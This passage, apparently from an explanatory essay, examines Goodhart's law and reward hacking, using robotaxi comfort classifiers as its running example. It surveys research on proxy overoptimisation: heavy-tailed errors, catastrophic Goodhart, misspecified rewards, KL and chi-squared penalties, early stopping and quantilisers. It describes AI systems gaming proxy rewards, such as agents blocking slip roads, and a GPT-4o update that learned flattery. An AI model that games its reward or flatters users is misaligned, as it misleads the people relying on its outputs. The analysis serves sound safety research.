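There is little direct laboratory evidence on whether the molecules work. When Renz and colleagues wrote, only a handful of studies had shown that designed molecules were active in a test tube. *Molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations* (2023), from the drug-design company Iktos, states that molecules from such searches often prove inactive once chemists make and test them. It attributes this mostly to overoptimisation but gives no figures. Inactive molecules would not settle the dispute anyway, because ordinary molecules with the same scores might have failed just as often.

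Two later studies support the view that searches leave the region where the classifier is reliable. In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) searched for EGFR drugs using three predicted properties: activity, resistance to breakdown in the body and ability to cross membranes. An unrestricted search found molecules with high predicted values, but they were far from the training data and unlike any known EGFR drug. When the researchers gave zero reward to molecules too different from the training data, the predicted values still rose, and the designs contained a ring structure characteristic of known EGFR drugs.

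The restricted search produced an approved drug, so the evidence for that molecule's activity doesn't depend on a classifier. This is encouraging, although a search required to stay close to known drugs is more likely to find an approved drug. The unrestricted molecules may have been bad, but their distance from the training data doesn't prove it.

Medina and Janet (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, come closer to measuring the harm. Half the apparent hits from the ordinary search were true hits. The share rose to three quarters when they changed the search to account for the uncertainty of each prediction.

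In one of their three tests, Medina and Janet used properties that software can calculate exactly, such as how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water, so they had a true value for every molecule. They added random error to these values to create an imperfect predictor, but they made the error grow with distance from the training data, so avoiding unfamiliar molecules was bound to help. A real classifier can give a wrong prediction with high confidence even for a molecule similar to its training data.

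To separate the two explanations of Renz and colleagues' result, a laboratory would have to test designed molecules alongside ordinary ones with the same optimisation score. If both groups failed equally often, the classifier's errors would explain the result, as Langevin and colleagues argue. If the designed molecules failed more often, the search would have added errors. A robotaxi company could make the same comparison by having passengers ride the planner's trajectories and ordinary ones with equal comfort scores, without telling them which were which.

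## Why some proxies survive optimisation and others fail

Optimising a proxy improved results in some of the cases above and spoiled them in others. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Target | Proxy | Optimiser | Check on the target | What failed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' NAVSIM planners | Good driving | Hand-written score with a pass-or-fail comfort term | Mostly reinforcement learning | Measures outside the score | Plans became rougher in four of seven pairs | The benchmark's second version has stricter comfort tests |
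| Rothenhäusler et al.'s simulated cars | Safe driving that passengers could accept | Reward for goals, collisions and leaving the road | Reinforcement learning | Limits on acceleration and jerk | Violent manoeuvres | Hard limits, after which collisions more than tripled |
| Stiennon and colleagues' summaries | Good summaries | Model of labellers' choices | Reinforcement learning | Labellers' comparisons | Heavy optimisation made summaries worse | Lighter optimisation |
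| Gao and colleagues' answers | High scores from a gold model | Smaller reward models | Best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning | The gold model itself | Gold scores rose, then fell | Larger proxies and more data |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Helpful answers | Several reward signals, including thumbs-up ratings | Reinforcement learning | Short user trial and testers' impressions | Flattery | Withdrawal and new tests |
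| Renz and colleagues' molecules | Activity against a protein | Activity classifier | Three molecule generators | Control classifiers | Control scores lagged, for disputed reasons | Langevin and colleagues used classifiers that agreed from the start |

Only Stiennon and colleagues had people judge the results across the range from light to heavy optimisation. The other studies relied on another score, a calculation or a short trial, so some apparent successes may be undetected failures. The remaining differences in outcome have three likely causes: the size of the proxy's rare errors, the things it leaves out and the strength of the search.

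### Light and heavy tails

In the earlier bell-curve example, searching more candidates always made the ride more comfortable on average. That result depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same sum, score = goal + error, with an error independent of the goal. They keep only the highest-scoring options and examine what happens to the goal as selection becomes stricter. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it does harm.

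Three kinds of error show the difference. Suppose comfort is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error always has a standard deviation of 0.087, so score and comfort have a correlation of 0.96. The error may follow a bell curve. It may instead follow an exponential distribution, in which each further increase of a given size makes it rarer by the same factor. Or it may follow a power law, here

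P(error > *x*) = (0.1/*x*)³ for *x* above 0.1

so that doubling the size makes an error only eight times rarer. The table gives the average comfort of the trajectories that a planner would keep.

| Trajectories kept | Bell curve | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 5 percent | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
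| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

Keeping the top 5 percent works well in every column. Stricter selection still helps a little under the bell curve, makes no difference under the exponential distribution and undoes nearly all the gain under the power law. For a score threshold *m* of at least 1.1, the power-law average is *m*/(2*m* − 1), which falls towards 0.5 as *m* grows.

When errors follow a power law, a very high score is weaker evidence of comfort than a moderate one. To reach a score of 2, a perfectly comfortable trajectory needs an error of 1 and a thoroughly uncomfortable one needs an error of 2, which is eight times rarer. To reach a score of 10, they need errors of 9 and 10, and the larger is only 1.4 times rarer, so comfort hardly affects which trajectories qualify. Under the bell curve, the uncomfortable trajectory's disadvantage grows with the threshold.

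El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit for heavy tails: if the correlation between score and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(ρ⁻² − 1) may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, a planner can keep roughly the top half, and with 0.99, the top 14 percent. To select the top 1 percent safely, it would need a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too strict for the example above, where it gives a limit of 30 percent although average comfort keeps rising until about the top 8 percent. This is partly because the paper's formulas use too large a variance for a goal spread evenly from 0 to 1. The warning still holds, because a correlation of 0.96 would look excellent in a validation report but doesn't measure how well the score tracks comfort in the tail.

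The researchers also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how far users' tastes drift towards what they have already seen. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with the goal. The version that scored highest on this measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. The researchers present this result only as suggestive, but suspect that such feedback between an algorithm and its users makes heavy tails more likely.

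### When small changes in behaviour produce huge scores

Heavy tails also weaken the common safeguard of keeping an optimised system close to its original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if a system's rewards have a heavy tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and almost no KL divergence from the original. They call this catastrophic Goodhart when the policies are no more useful than the original.

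Suppose scores above 10,000 originally occur once in a trillion outputs, and optimisation makes them occur once in 1,000. The average score rises by more than 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats. The other 999 outputs in every 1,000 are no better or worse than before, so average quality hardly changes. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats could raise the average by at most 0.2.

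Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty on divergence can raise true utility indefinitely, provided that true utility has no upper limit and is independent of the error, and that both are light-tailed.

They then looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models for language. They scored 30,000 strings of random text fragments with each model, and another 16,000 chatbot-written texts with the larger one. The scores looked light-tailed except in one ambiguous test on random strings. A search for high-scoring strings also found little to exploit. Using its best string 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and add about 13 nats of KL divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and a light-tailed score suggests but does not prove a light-tailed error.

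Engineers could run the same test on a comfort classifier by scoring many generated trajectories and plotting the log-odds. Plotting the probabilities would be uninformative because they cannot exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, and bounding the comfort term does stop one extreme value from outweighing progress and the other terms in a planner's total. But a planner choosing by comfort alone would pick the same bad trajectory with either score, because converting log-odds to probabilities doesn't change the order of the trajectories.

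### Errors that depend on the ride

If a score's errors are independent of comfort, selecting by that score cannot make passengers worse off on average than choosing at random, because a more comfortable trajectory is always at least as likely to pass a score threshold as a less comfortable one. This is why the power-law column never falls below 0.50. So if a planner that selects by score produces worse rides on average than a random choice among the same trajectories, the score's errors must depend on comfort.

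Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, yet the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues explain this apparent conflict by dependence between the proxy's error and utility. In their counterexample, utility follows a standard normal distribution and the error averages zero at every level of utility. The proxy measures utility exactly when it is below −1 or above 1, and in between adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large positive errors. The paper gives the limiting utility as 0, but the calculation gives 1. With either value, utility stops rising while the score can grow without limit.

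A small change to this example makes optimisation harmful, even though no error has a heavy tail. Suppose the classifier is exact except on trajectories more than one standard deviation less comfortable than average, where its error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Comfortable trajectories outnumber uncomfortable ones by more than three to one among those that score at least 2, but are outnumbered 17 to one among those that score at least 4.

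The classifier misjudges the sway on the patched road for the same reason that the sway makes passengers ill, so its error depends on their comfort. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if such errors have the heaviest tail where the goal is lowest, optimisation can drive the expected goal down without limit. Passenger comfort presumably has a floor, so for a planner the theorem is mainly a reason to check the classifier's errors separately for good and bad rides.

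A low average error doesn't rule any of this out. If the average error over ordinary rides is *e*, the average error over a group that makes up a fraction δ of them can be as large as *e*/δ. If a planner can concentrate on one trajectory in a million, the error there could be 0.1 even if the average were 0.0000001, which is too low for any test with passengers to establish. The average doesn't bound the error on trajectories that never occur in ordinary rides.

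### What the score leaves out

Some proxies fail because they omit something people care about. In their survey, Wang and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for outputs that receive the same score even though they differ in what the proxy omits. The trajectories that tied under NAVSIM, 147 on average, are an example. Ties alone would neither favour nor penalise the missing quality, but a planner sacrifices it when doing so improves its score on something else.

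In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this. The state of the world is a list of features, and true utility rises with each of them. The proxy depends on only some of the features. Resources are limited, so a cost function that also rises with every feature determines which states are possible. Each feature has a minimum value, and the two utility functions and the cost function are continuous. The optimiser moves through possible states towards the highest proxy utility.

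Every omitted feature then ends at its lowest value. If the optimiser had reached the highest proxy utility with an omitted feature still above its minimum, lowering that feature slightly would free resources without changing proxy utility. Using those resources on a feature the proxy counts would raise proxy utility, so the optimiser could not have been at the maximum.

An example with two features by the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, adapts easily to a car. Let *x* be smoothness over the patches and *y* freedom from sway. Comfort is *x* + *y*, neither can be negative, and the car's options are limited by

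2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The classifier counts only *x*. If the car starts with *x* = *y* = 3, one possible route to the highest score is:

| Smoothness (*x*, the proxy) | Freedom from sway (*y*) | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first the car uses spare resources, and comfort rises with the classifier's score. Once these run out, the car can gain smoothness only by swaying more. The most comfortable ride possible has *x* = *y* = 3.32, for a total of 6.64, but the ride the classifier scores highest has the maximum sway.

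### A critique of the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility arbitrarily low. The central condition, compactness, roughly requires that going far enough in any direction from any acceptable state either exceeds the budget or makes utility unacceptable.

Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough. If the car in the example starts at *x* = *y* = 2, its initial comfort is 4 and optimisation raises it to 4.25, because the lower limit on *y* stops the trade before it does any net harm. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. Comfort probably has one, and a proxy for comfort can still fail.

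Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds when no best possible state has all the omitted features at their minimum. In that case, optimising the proxy never produces the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance holds when at least one omitted feature is now above its minimum, and reducing it to the minimum would make things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. In that case, optimising the proxy eventually does harm.

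The example meets Actual Balance when the car starts at 3 and 3, because no ride with maximum sway has comfort above 4.25. It fails the condition when the car starts at 2 and 2. This suggests that an already good ride has more to lose from optimisation than a bad one, which is consistent with the result for the NAVSIM planner NoRD, which started from the lowest score and improved.

Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states from better to worse. This suits comfort, because a passenger can say which of two rides was better without being able to say that one was twice as comfortable. If comfort does have a meaningful scale, Neth also measures the loss against two baselines. In the example, the classifier's choice is 2.40 units of comfort below the best possible ride and 1.75 below the starting point at 3 and 3. It would be worth measuring sway properly and optimising comfort directly if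 the burden of measuring sway were equivalent to less than 2.40 units of comfort.

Real driving fits the model only in part. A planner has to trade one kind of comfort for another when both compete for road space or time, as smoothness and freedom from sway do on the patched road. But some features improve together. Braking earlier reduces jerk and also reassures a nervous passenger, so optimising for a classifier that omits nervousness may still reduce it. The theorem covers such cases only once no joint gains remain. It also describes the end point of optimisation but not how quickly the optimiser gets there, and a planner choosing among five ordinary trajectories may never get near that point.

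### More capable optimisers

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how an optimiser's capability affects the outcome. They built nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments, trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four cases the agents' behaviour changed abruptly as model capacity increased. Overall, more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than less capable ones, a finding quoted in the legal paper *Governing AI Agents* (2025).

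One of the abrupt changes came in a traffic simulation, where more capable agents suddenly did worse on the true goal. An example with invented numbers shows how a reasonable proxy, average speed, can fail this way. Suppose 20 cars are travelling on a main road at 30 metres per second, and one car wants to join. If it joins, all 21 cars slow to 27 metres per second. If it stops on the slip road, the other 20 keep moving at 30 and the average speed is 28.6, so stopping scores better on the proxy. But if the stopped car waits five minutes, the average time to cover the next kilometre rises from 37 to 48 seconds. An agent that never discovers stopping will join the road, and the proxy will appear to work.

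Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of flaw in a proxy, and a comfort score could have all of them. A misweighted proxy counts the right things in the wrong proportions, like a planner that gives progress three times the weight of comfort. A proxy with an ontological flaw uses different quantities to capture a concept, such as jerk in place of passengers' feelings. A proxy with a scope flaw measures over too narrow a domain, as a classifier trained on 30-second clips does.

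The abrupt changes are a problem for testing because engineers who find no trouble when they try a comfort classifier with a weak planner may then install a stronger planner and get behaviour that didn't appear in the first test. However, four of the nine flawed proxies produced no fall in true reward, so a flaw in a proxy doesn't guarantee a failure. Gao and colleagues' larger language model also exploited its proxy no more than the smaller one did.

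### Why limited search usually helps

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) supports the use of imperfect proxies when search is limited. It studies agents that are rewarded for outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them. The agent starts with a mixture of the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. It then shifts probability towards policies with a high proxy reward, while a penalty on KL divergence keeps it near this mixture. A parameter λ sets the optimisation pressure.

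Goldilocks' law is the proven result that some proxy and some positive λ do better than the starting mixture, however little information the designer can communicate. The proof requires that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value, since otherwise choosing among them could not improve the outcome.

An invented example with three trajectories illustrates the mechanism. At first, a car drives each of two ordinary trajectories 49.5 percent of the time. Their comfort is 0.5 and 0.8, and their scores are 0.5 and 0.7. The car drives the third, sickening trajectory 1 percent of the time, and this one has a comfort of 0 but a score of 1. Optimisation makes each trajectory's probability proportional to its original probability times e^(λ × score).

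| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Chance of the sickening trajectory | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.68 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.56 |
| 20 | 89% | 0.09 |

When λ is small, average comfort changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance between score and comfort under the original mixture. Optimising a proxy that is positively correlated with comfort on ordinary trajectories will therefore improve average comfort at first, even if the proxy's highest scores are completely wrong. This result applies directly to a planner that starts from ordinary driving. It doesn't determine the best value of λ, which in the example depends on the sickening trajectory's score and how often that trajectory occurs.

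Marklund and colleagues start from settings where an ignorant agent is too incompetent to do much damage, like an untrained robot that falls over. This fits a car less well, because a car driven at random is dangerous. The sensible starting mixture for a planner is competent driving, which already contains a great deal of information about what passengers want.

The same paper argues that unlimited optimisation is safe only if the designer supplies an enormous amount of information. Its lower bound on that information, in bits, is a measure of how hard good outcomes are to identify, divided by the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If the required performance is 0.5, the bound's baseline for an arbitrary objective is 0.01 and no outcome can be brought about with a probability above one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3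 million bits. Each comfortable-or-uncomfortable label carries at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million rated rides.

That figure assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, which is false for rides. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of equally good outcomes and argue that the requirement could remain huge. It might be much smaller for a planner, because some gentle way of approaching a junction is usually available, even though a particular eight seconds of driving may be attainable only in very rare traffic. If the most attainable group were available half the time, the bound in the example would fall to about 5 bits. The theorem would then no longer show that a safe classifier is impractical, though it would not prove that a small one is safe.

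### Proxies that can never mislead

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is safe at any level of search. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that when an agent may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, this is possible only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. (They leave aside proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.)

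The requirement is strict because expected rewards are averages. Suppose a car can take a bend in three ways, with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the true comfort of each is 0, 0.9 and 1. The scores rank the three ways correctly. A car that always uses the middle way has an average score of 0.5 and average comfort of 0.9. But a car that uses the worst way 45 percent of the time and the best way 55 percent of the time averages 0.55 on both, so it scores higher than the first car even though its passengers are less comfortable on average.

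If the planner must pick one of the three and use it every time, the problem disappears, because a higher score always means a better ride. Skalse and colleagues prove that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist for finite sets of policies. A finite set is closer to the situation of a planner that selects from a fixed list, but the proof doesn't guarantee that any particular comfort classifier will work, since it would have to rank every option in the set correctly. Over many bends, a planner's choices also form a mixture, like those of the car that alternates between the best and the worst.

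Being hackable in this sense is a mild defect, since maximising the score in the example would always lead to the most comfortable option. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan therefore use a different test in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They define reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and ending up with a lower true reward than that policy achieves. In their driving example, the base policy is typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. A robotaxi company could apply it by comparing how comfortable passengers are with the optimised planner and with the planner it would replace.

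Without such a comparison, the company would not know whether its planner had already over-optimised the classifier's score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the point of failure in advance, and that harm under strong optimisation is plausibly the default. The evidence supports the first claim. Gao and colleagues could predict the far end of their best-of-*n* curve only after measuring its earlier part with the gold model. The second claim is less certain, because the formal results behind it vary with the tails and dependence of the errors, which researchers have seldom measured.

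## Limiting how far the proxy is optimised

Engineers who can't tell in advance where optimising a comfort score starts to harm passengers can limit the optimisation and hope to stop before that point. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the intuition that discovering how to exploit a reward should take more optimisation than discovering the behaviour the designers wanted. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which surveys open problems in the theory of agents, suggests that Manheim and Garrabrant's four effects appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If that is right, a limit should do more to prevent the sway on the patched road than the ordinary overrating of the highest-scoring trajectory.

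### Choosing from a limited set

The simplest limit is to let the planner choose only among trajectories that another program proposes. DriveIRL, the planner that Phan-Minh and colleagues tested on the road in Las Vegas, works this way. Its generator applies a range of constant accelerations along the route, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s², and joins each one smoothly to the car's present position. This usually gives 50 to 150 trajectories. A safety filter then checks what would happen if the car followed each trajectory for one second and then braked firmly while the other vehicles braked hard, and it rejects any trajectory for which the gap ahead would fall below 1.5 metres.

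A small neural network scores the remaining trajectories, using features such as maximum jerk, time to collision and continuity with the past second of driving. It learned from more than 500 hours of expert driving. Training raises

P(τ*) = e^r(τ*) / Σ e^r(τ)

where *r* is the score, τ* is the proposal closest to what the human driver did, and the sum covers all the proposals.

If a comfort classifier scored the proposals, this generator would block two of the exploits described earlier, however wrong the classifier was about them. It never proposes a trajectory that shakes by a centimetre every tenth of a second, and it never proposes a weave, because every proposal returns to the lane centre. The same restriction means the car can't steer around a pothole.

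Phan-Minh and colleagues measured how much the restriction lowers comfort. On a comfort score with the same limits as NAVSIM's, human drivers averaged 0.962, the proposals closest to the human trajectories averaged 0.880, and the planner's own choices averaged 0.851. About three quarters of the gap between the planner and the human drivers therefore came from the proposals, and the rest from the scoring.

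In closed-loop tests, DriveIRL scored 0.815 for comfort with the safety filter and 0.830 without it. A standard car-following formula scored 0.898. The researchers call their comfort scores a lower bound because the simulator moved the car directly to its planned positions, which exaggerated jerk. On the road without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles with no such takeovers. These distances are too short to show much about comfort.

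*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) kept the learned scoring but replaced the generator with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates sequences of actions and returns most often to the most promising ones. Each sequence sets one of five jerk values every half-second for eight seconds, so about 150 billion are possible. The search runs 400 iterations, guided by a hand-written reward for safety, speed and gentle motion. It passes 100 promising trajectories to a network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving, which selects the most human-like one.

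The researchers tested four planners on public roads in Las Vegas. The table gives the average miles between events, so higher is better.

| Planner | Miles driven | Safety takeover | Discomfort, tagged by test team | Mild uncomfortable braking, tagged by test team | Mild uncomfortable braking, according to a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 7.7 | 1.40 | 2.83 | 7.24 |
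| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 1.4 | 1.74 | 3.22 | 64.3 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 87.9 | 6.8 | 1.05 | 3.26 | 17.58 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 17.9 | 2.42 | 12.78 | 15.79 |

A planner that uses tree search alone drives the search's top trajectory, while TreeIRL uses a learned score to choose among 100 trajectories. That choice raised the distance between uncomfortable events from 1.40 to 2.42 miles, so a small amount of selection by a learned score seems to have improved the ride. In simulation, though, violations of the acceleration limit rose from 0.49 to 0.56 per run, while sudden brake taps fell from 0.27 to 0.22. On the road, takeovers as a whole were about 12 times rarer with TreeIRL than with DriveIRL. Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL as roughly a hundred times safer, but that figure applies to takeovers to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead.

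The last column comes from a real comfort classifier, which predicts from the car's motion whether people would label its braking uncomfortable. It flagged one mild event in DriveIRL's 64.3 miles, where the test team tagged about 20. By the classifier's count, DriveIRL went four times as far as TreeIRL between mild events, but by the test team's count it went only a quarter as far. No planner had optimised this classifier's score, so search didn't cause the disagreement. Even so, a company using the score to choose among just four planners would have picked one that its own testers found much worse.

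Limiting the set of proposals too much can also reduce comfort. DriveIRL's filter made it safer but cut the distance between uncomfortable events from 1.74 to 1.05 miles. Tomov and colleagues suggest that once the filter has removed the risky proposals, the rest may not be varied enough to include a comfortable one.

A limited set of proposals doesn't rule out every exploit. TreeIRL's jerk values allow a slow surge in which the car alternates between 2.5 seconds of jerk at +1 m/s³ and 2.5 seconds at −1 m/s³, so its acceleration swings between −1.25 and +1.25 m/s². The hand-written reward discourages this but doesn't forbid it. Neither study varied the number of proposals to test whether a larger set led the planner to exploit the learned score.

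### Penalising distance from ordinary driving

A KL penalty lets the planner consider any trajectory that ordinary driving might produce, but charges it for changing how often it drives each one. The planner maximises

average score − β × KL divergence from ordinary driving

With the penalty, the optimum is to multiply each trajectory's ordinary probability by e^(score/β) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The earlier example with one sickening trajectory in 100 followed this rule, with λ equal to 1/β. A strong penalty improved average comfort there, and a weak one made it much worse. A penalty therefore helps only if it is strong enough, and the score alone is not enough to determine the required strength.

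Best-of-*n* limits KL divergence without an explicit penalty, and the earlier formula for it follows in a few steps. Let *u* be the share of ordinary trajectories that the winner outscores. One of the *n* candidates must land at *u* and the other *n* − 1 below it, so the density of *u* is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single random draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio. Since the average of log *u* is −1/*n*,

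KL = log *n* + (*n* − 1)(−1/*n*) = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For 50 candidates this is 3.91 − 0.98 = 2.93 nats, and for 150 it is 5.01 − 0.99 = 4.02 nats. The formula assumes that the candidates are random samples of ordinary driving and that no two scores tie, so it doesn't apply to DriveIRL's hand-built proposals.

In language-model training, the penalty compares the probabilities of the next action. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue that this is not enough when actions have lasting effects. In one of their simulations, a program gives insulin to diabetic patients, and its proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The optimised program gives only slightly less insulin at each step than the program it started from, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. A car could go wrong the same way. Each steering movement in the sway might be one a human driver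 could easily make in that position, even though human drivers hardly ever weave for half an hour.

They therefore penalise changes in the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average of (optimised frequency / ordinary frequency − 1)

where the average is over what the optimised policy visits. This charges much more for situations that are rare in ordinary driving. Suppose the optimised car spends 1 percent of its time in a state that takes up one part in 10,000 of ordinary driving. The KL divergence is 0.04 nats and χ² is about 1. If the state takes up only one part in a million, the KL divergence merely doubles to 0.08, while χ² rises to 100. (The slow growth of KL divergence is also why heavy-tailed scores defeat it.)

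The change comes with a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation between proxy and true reward under ordinary behaviour, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under ordinary behaviour. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*

With *r* = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.4 and χ² = 0.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.125. If χ² is 1 instead, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward might fall. The theorem adds up rewards state by state, so the guarantee can cover motion sickness only if the state includes how long the car has been swaying.

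The researchers tested the idea in several simulations. In the traffic simulation, a few automated cars drive among human-driven ones. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is negative total travel time. The table gives true reward, so higher is better. Traffic and glucose values are in thousands.

| | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
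|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

Without a penalty, traffic became about 25 times worse because the automated cars blocked the slip roads. With the χ² penalty on states and actions, the cars achieved 84 percent of the improvement available from training on the true reward, compared with 70 percent for the usual KL penalty. In glucose control, the χ² penalty achieved 86 percent, while the KL penalty on actions produced no improvement. Penalising states accounted for most of this difference, since a KL penalty on states and actions scored −48.9. In pandemic control, even the χ² penalty on states and actions achieved only 11 percent.

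They also optimised a chatbot against a small reward model and scored it with a larger one. Its score from the larger model was 16.37 before optimisation, 9.16 after optimisation without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. Whether the penalty covered states as well as actions made no difference here, because each answer counts as a single step.

These figures make every penalty look better than it would in practice, because each comes from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A robotaxi company would have to find that strength by testing on passengers. The χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, and the theory suggests a value that depends on *r*. But the χ² penalty is harder to compute, because no formula gives the occupancy measure directly. A second network has to learn to distinguish the optimised policy's behaviour from ordinary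 behaviour, and the planner might learn to exploit that network too.

For a car, the main drawback of penalising unusual states is that the penalty would discourage emergency braking as well as endless weaving, because emergencies are also rare. Hard comfort limits caused a similar problem in simulation, where they made cars crash more often. Engineers could avoid this by switching the penalty off whenever every ordinary trajectory fails the safety filter.

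### Stopping before the target can fall

Engineers could also optimise without a penalty and stop early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper by Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, uses geometry to work out when to stop.

We can describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is then a point, and the possible policies together fill a solid with flat faces. Average reward is a linear function on this solid, so the proxy and the target each have a direction in which they rise fastest. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight along the proxy's direction also raises the target. Eventually the optimiser reaches a face and has to move along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. That direction may lower the target.

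Suppose engineers know that the target's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. If the optimiser is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it is moving at an angle of at most φ + θ to the target's. The target cannot fall as long as this is no more than 90 degrees. Engineers can't see the target, but they can observe φ, because the proxy rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate. They should therefore stop when

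rate at which the proxy rises < sin θ × its fastest possible rate

For θ = 30 degrees, this means stopping once the rate drops below half. Under steepest ascent the rate never increases, so there is no reason to wait for it to recover.

Because this rule protects against the worst case, it can stop the optimiser when further movement would still raise the target. With θ = 30 and φ = 70 degrees, the rule stops the optimiser because the target could be as much as 100 degrees from the direction of movement, in which case each further unit of movement would lower it by 0.17. But the target could also be only 40 degrees away, and then each unit would raise it by 0.77.

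Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial problems, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. They optimised proxies at various angles from the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. With the stopping rule it never fell, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the other experiments, true reward did not fall even without the rule, so stopping early could only reduce it.

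A company would also struggle to find the angle θ for a comfort classifier. θ depends on the classifier's errors in every possible state, even those no passenger has experienced, so it can be large even when the classifier correlates well with comfort on ordinary rides. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements or from the amount of training data, but the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low. The χ² guarantee is easier to use because it depends only on the correlation during ordinary driving.

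### Choosing at random among the best

A *quantiliser* picks at random from the top-scoring options instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the idea, which came from its researcher Jessica Taylor. Her example of the danger of choosing the highest-scoring option was a system that is told to win money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. For comfort, the planner would sample many trajectories from a model of ordinary driving, rank them by the classifier's score, keep the top fraction *q*, and drive one of those at random.

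This limits the harm that a bad classifier can do. Let *D*(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ in ordinary driving, and let *h*(τ) be the harm it does, which is never negative. The trajectories that the planner keeps have a total ordinary probability of *q*, so it drives each of them with probability *D*(τ)/*q* and never drives the others. Therefore

expected harm ≤ Σ (*D*(τ)/*q*) × *h*(τ) = (1/*q*) × expected harm of ordinary driving

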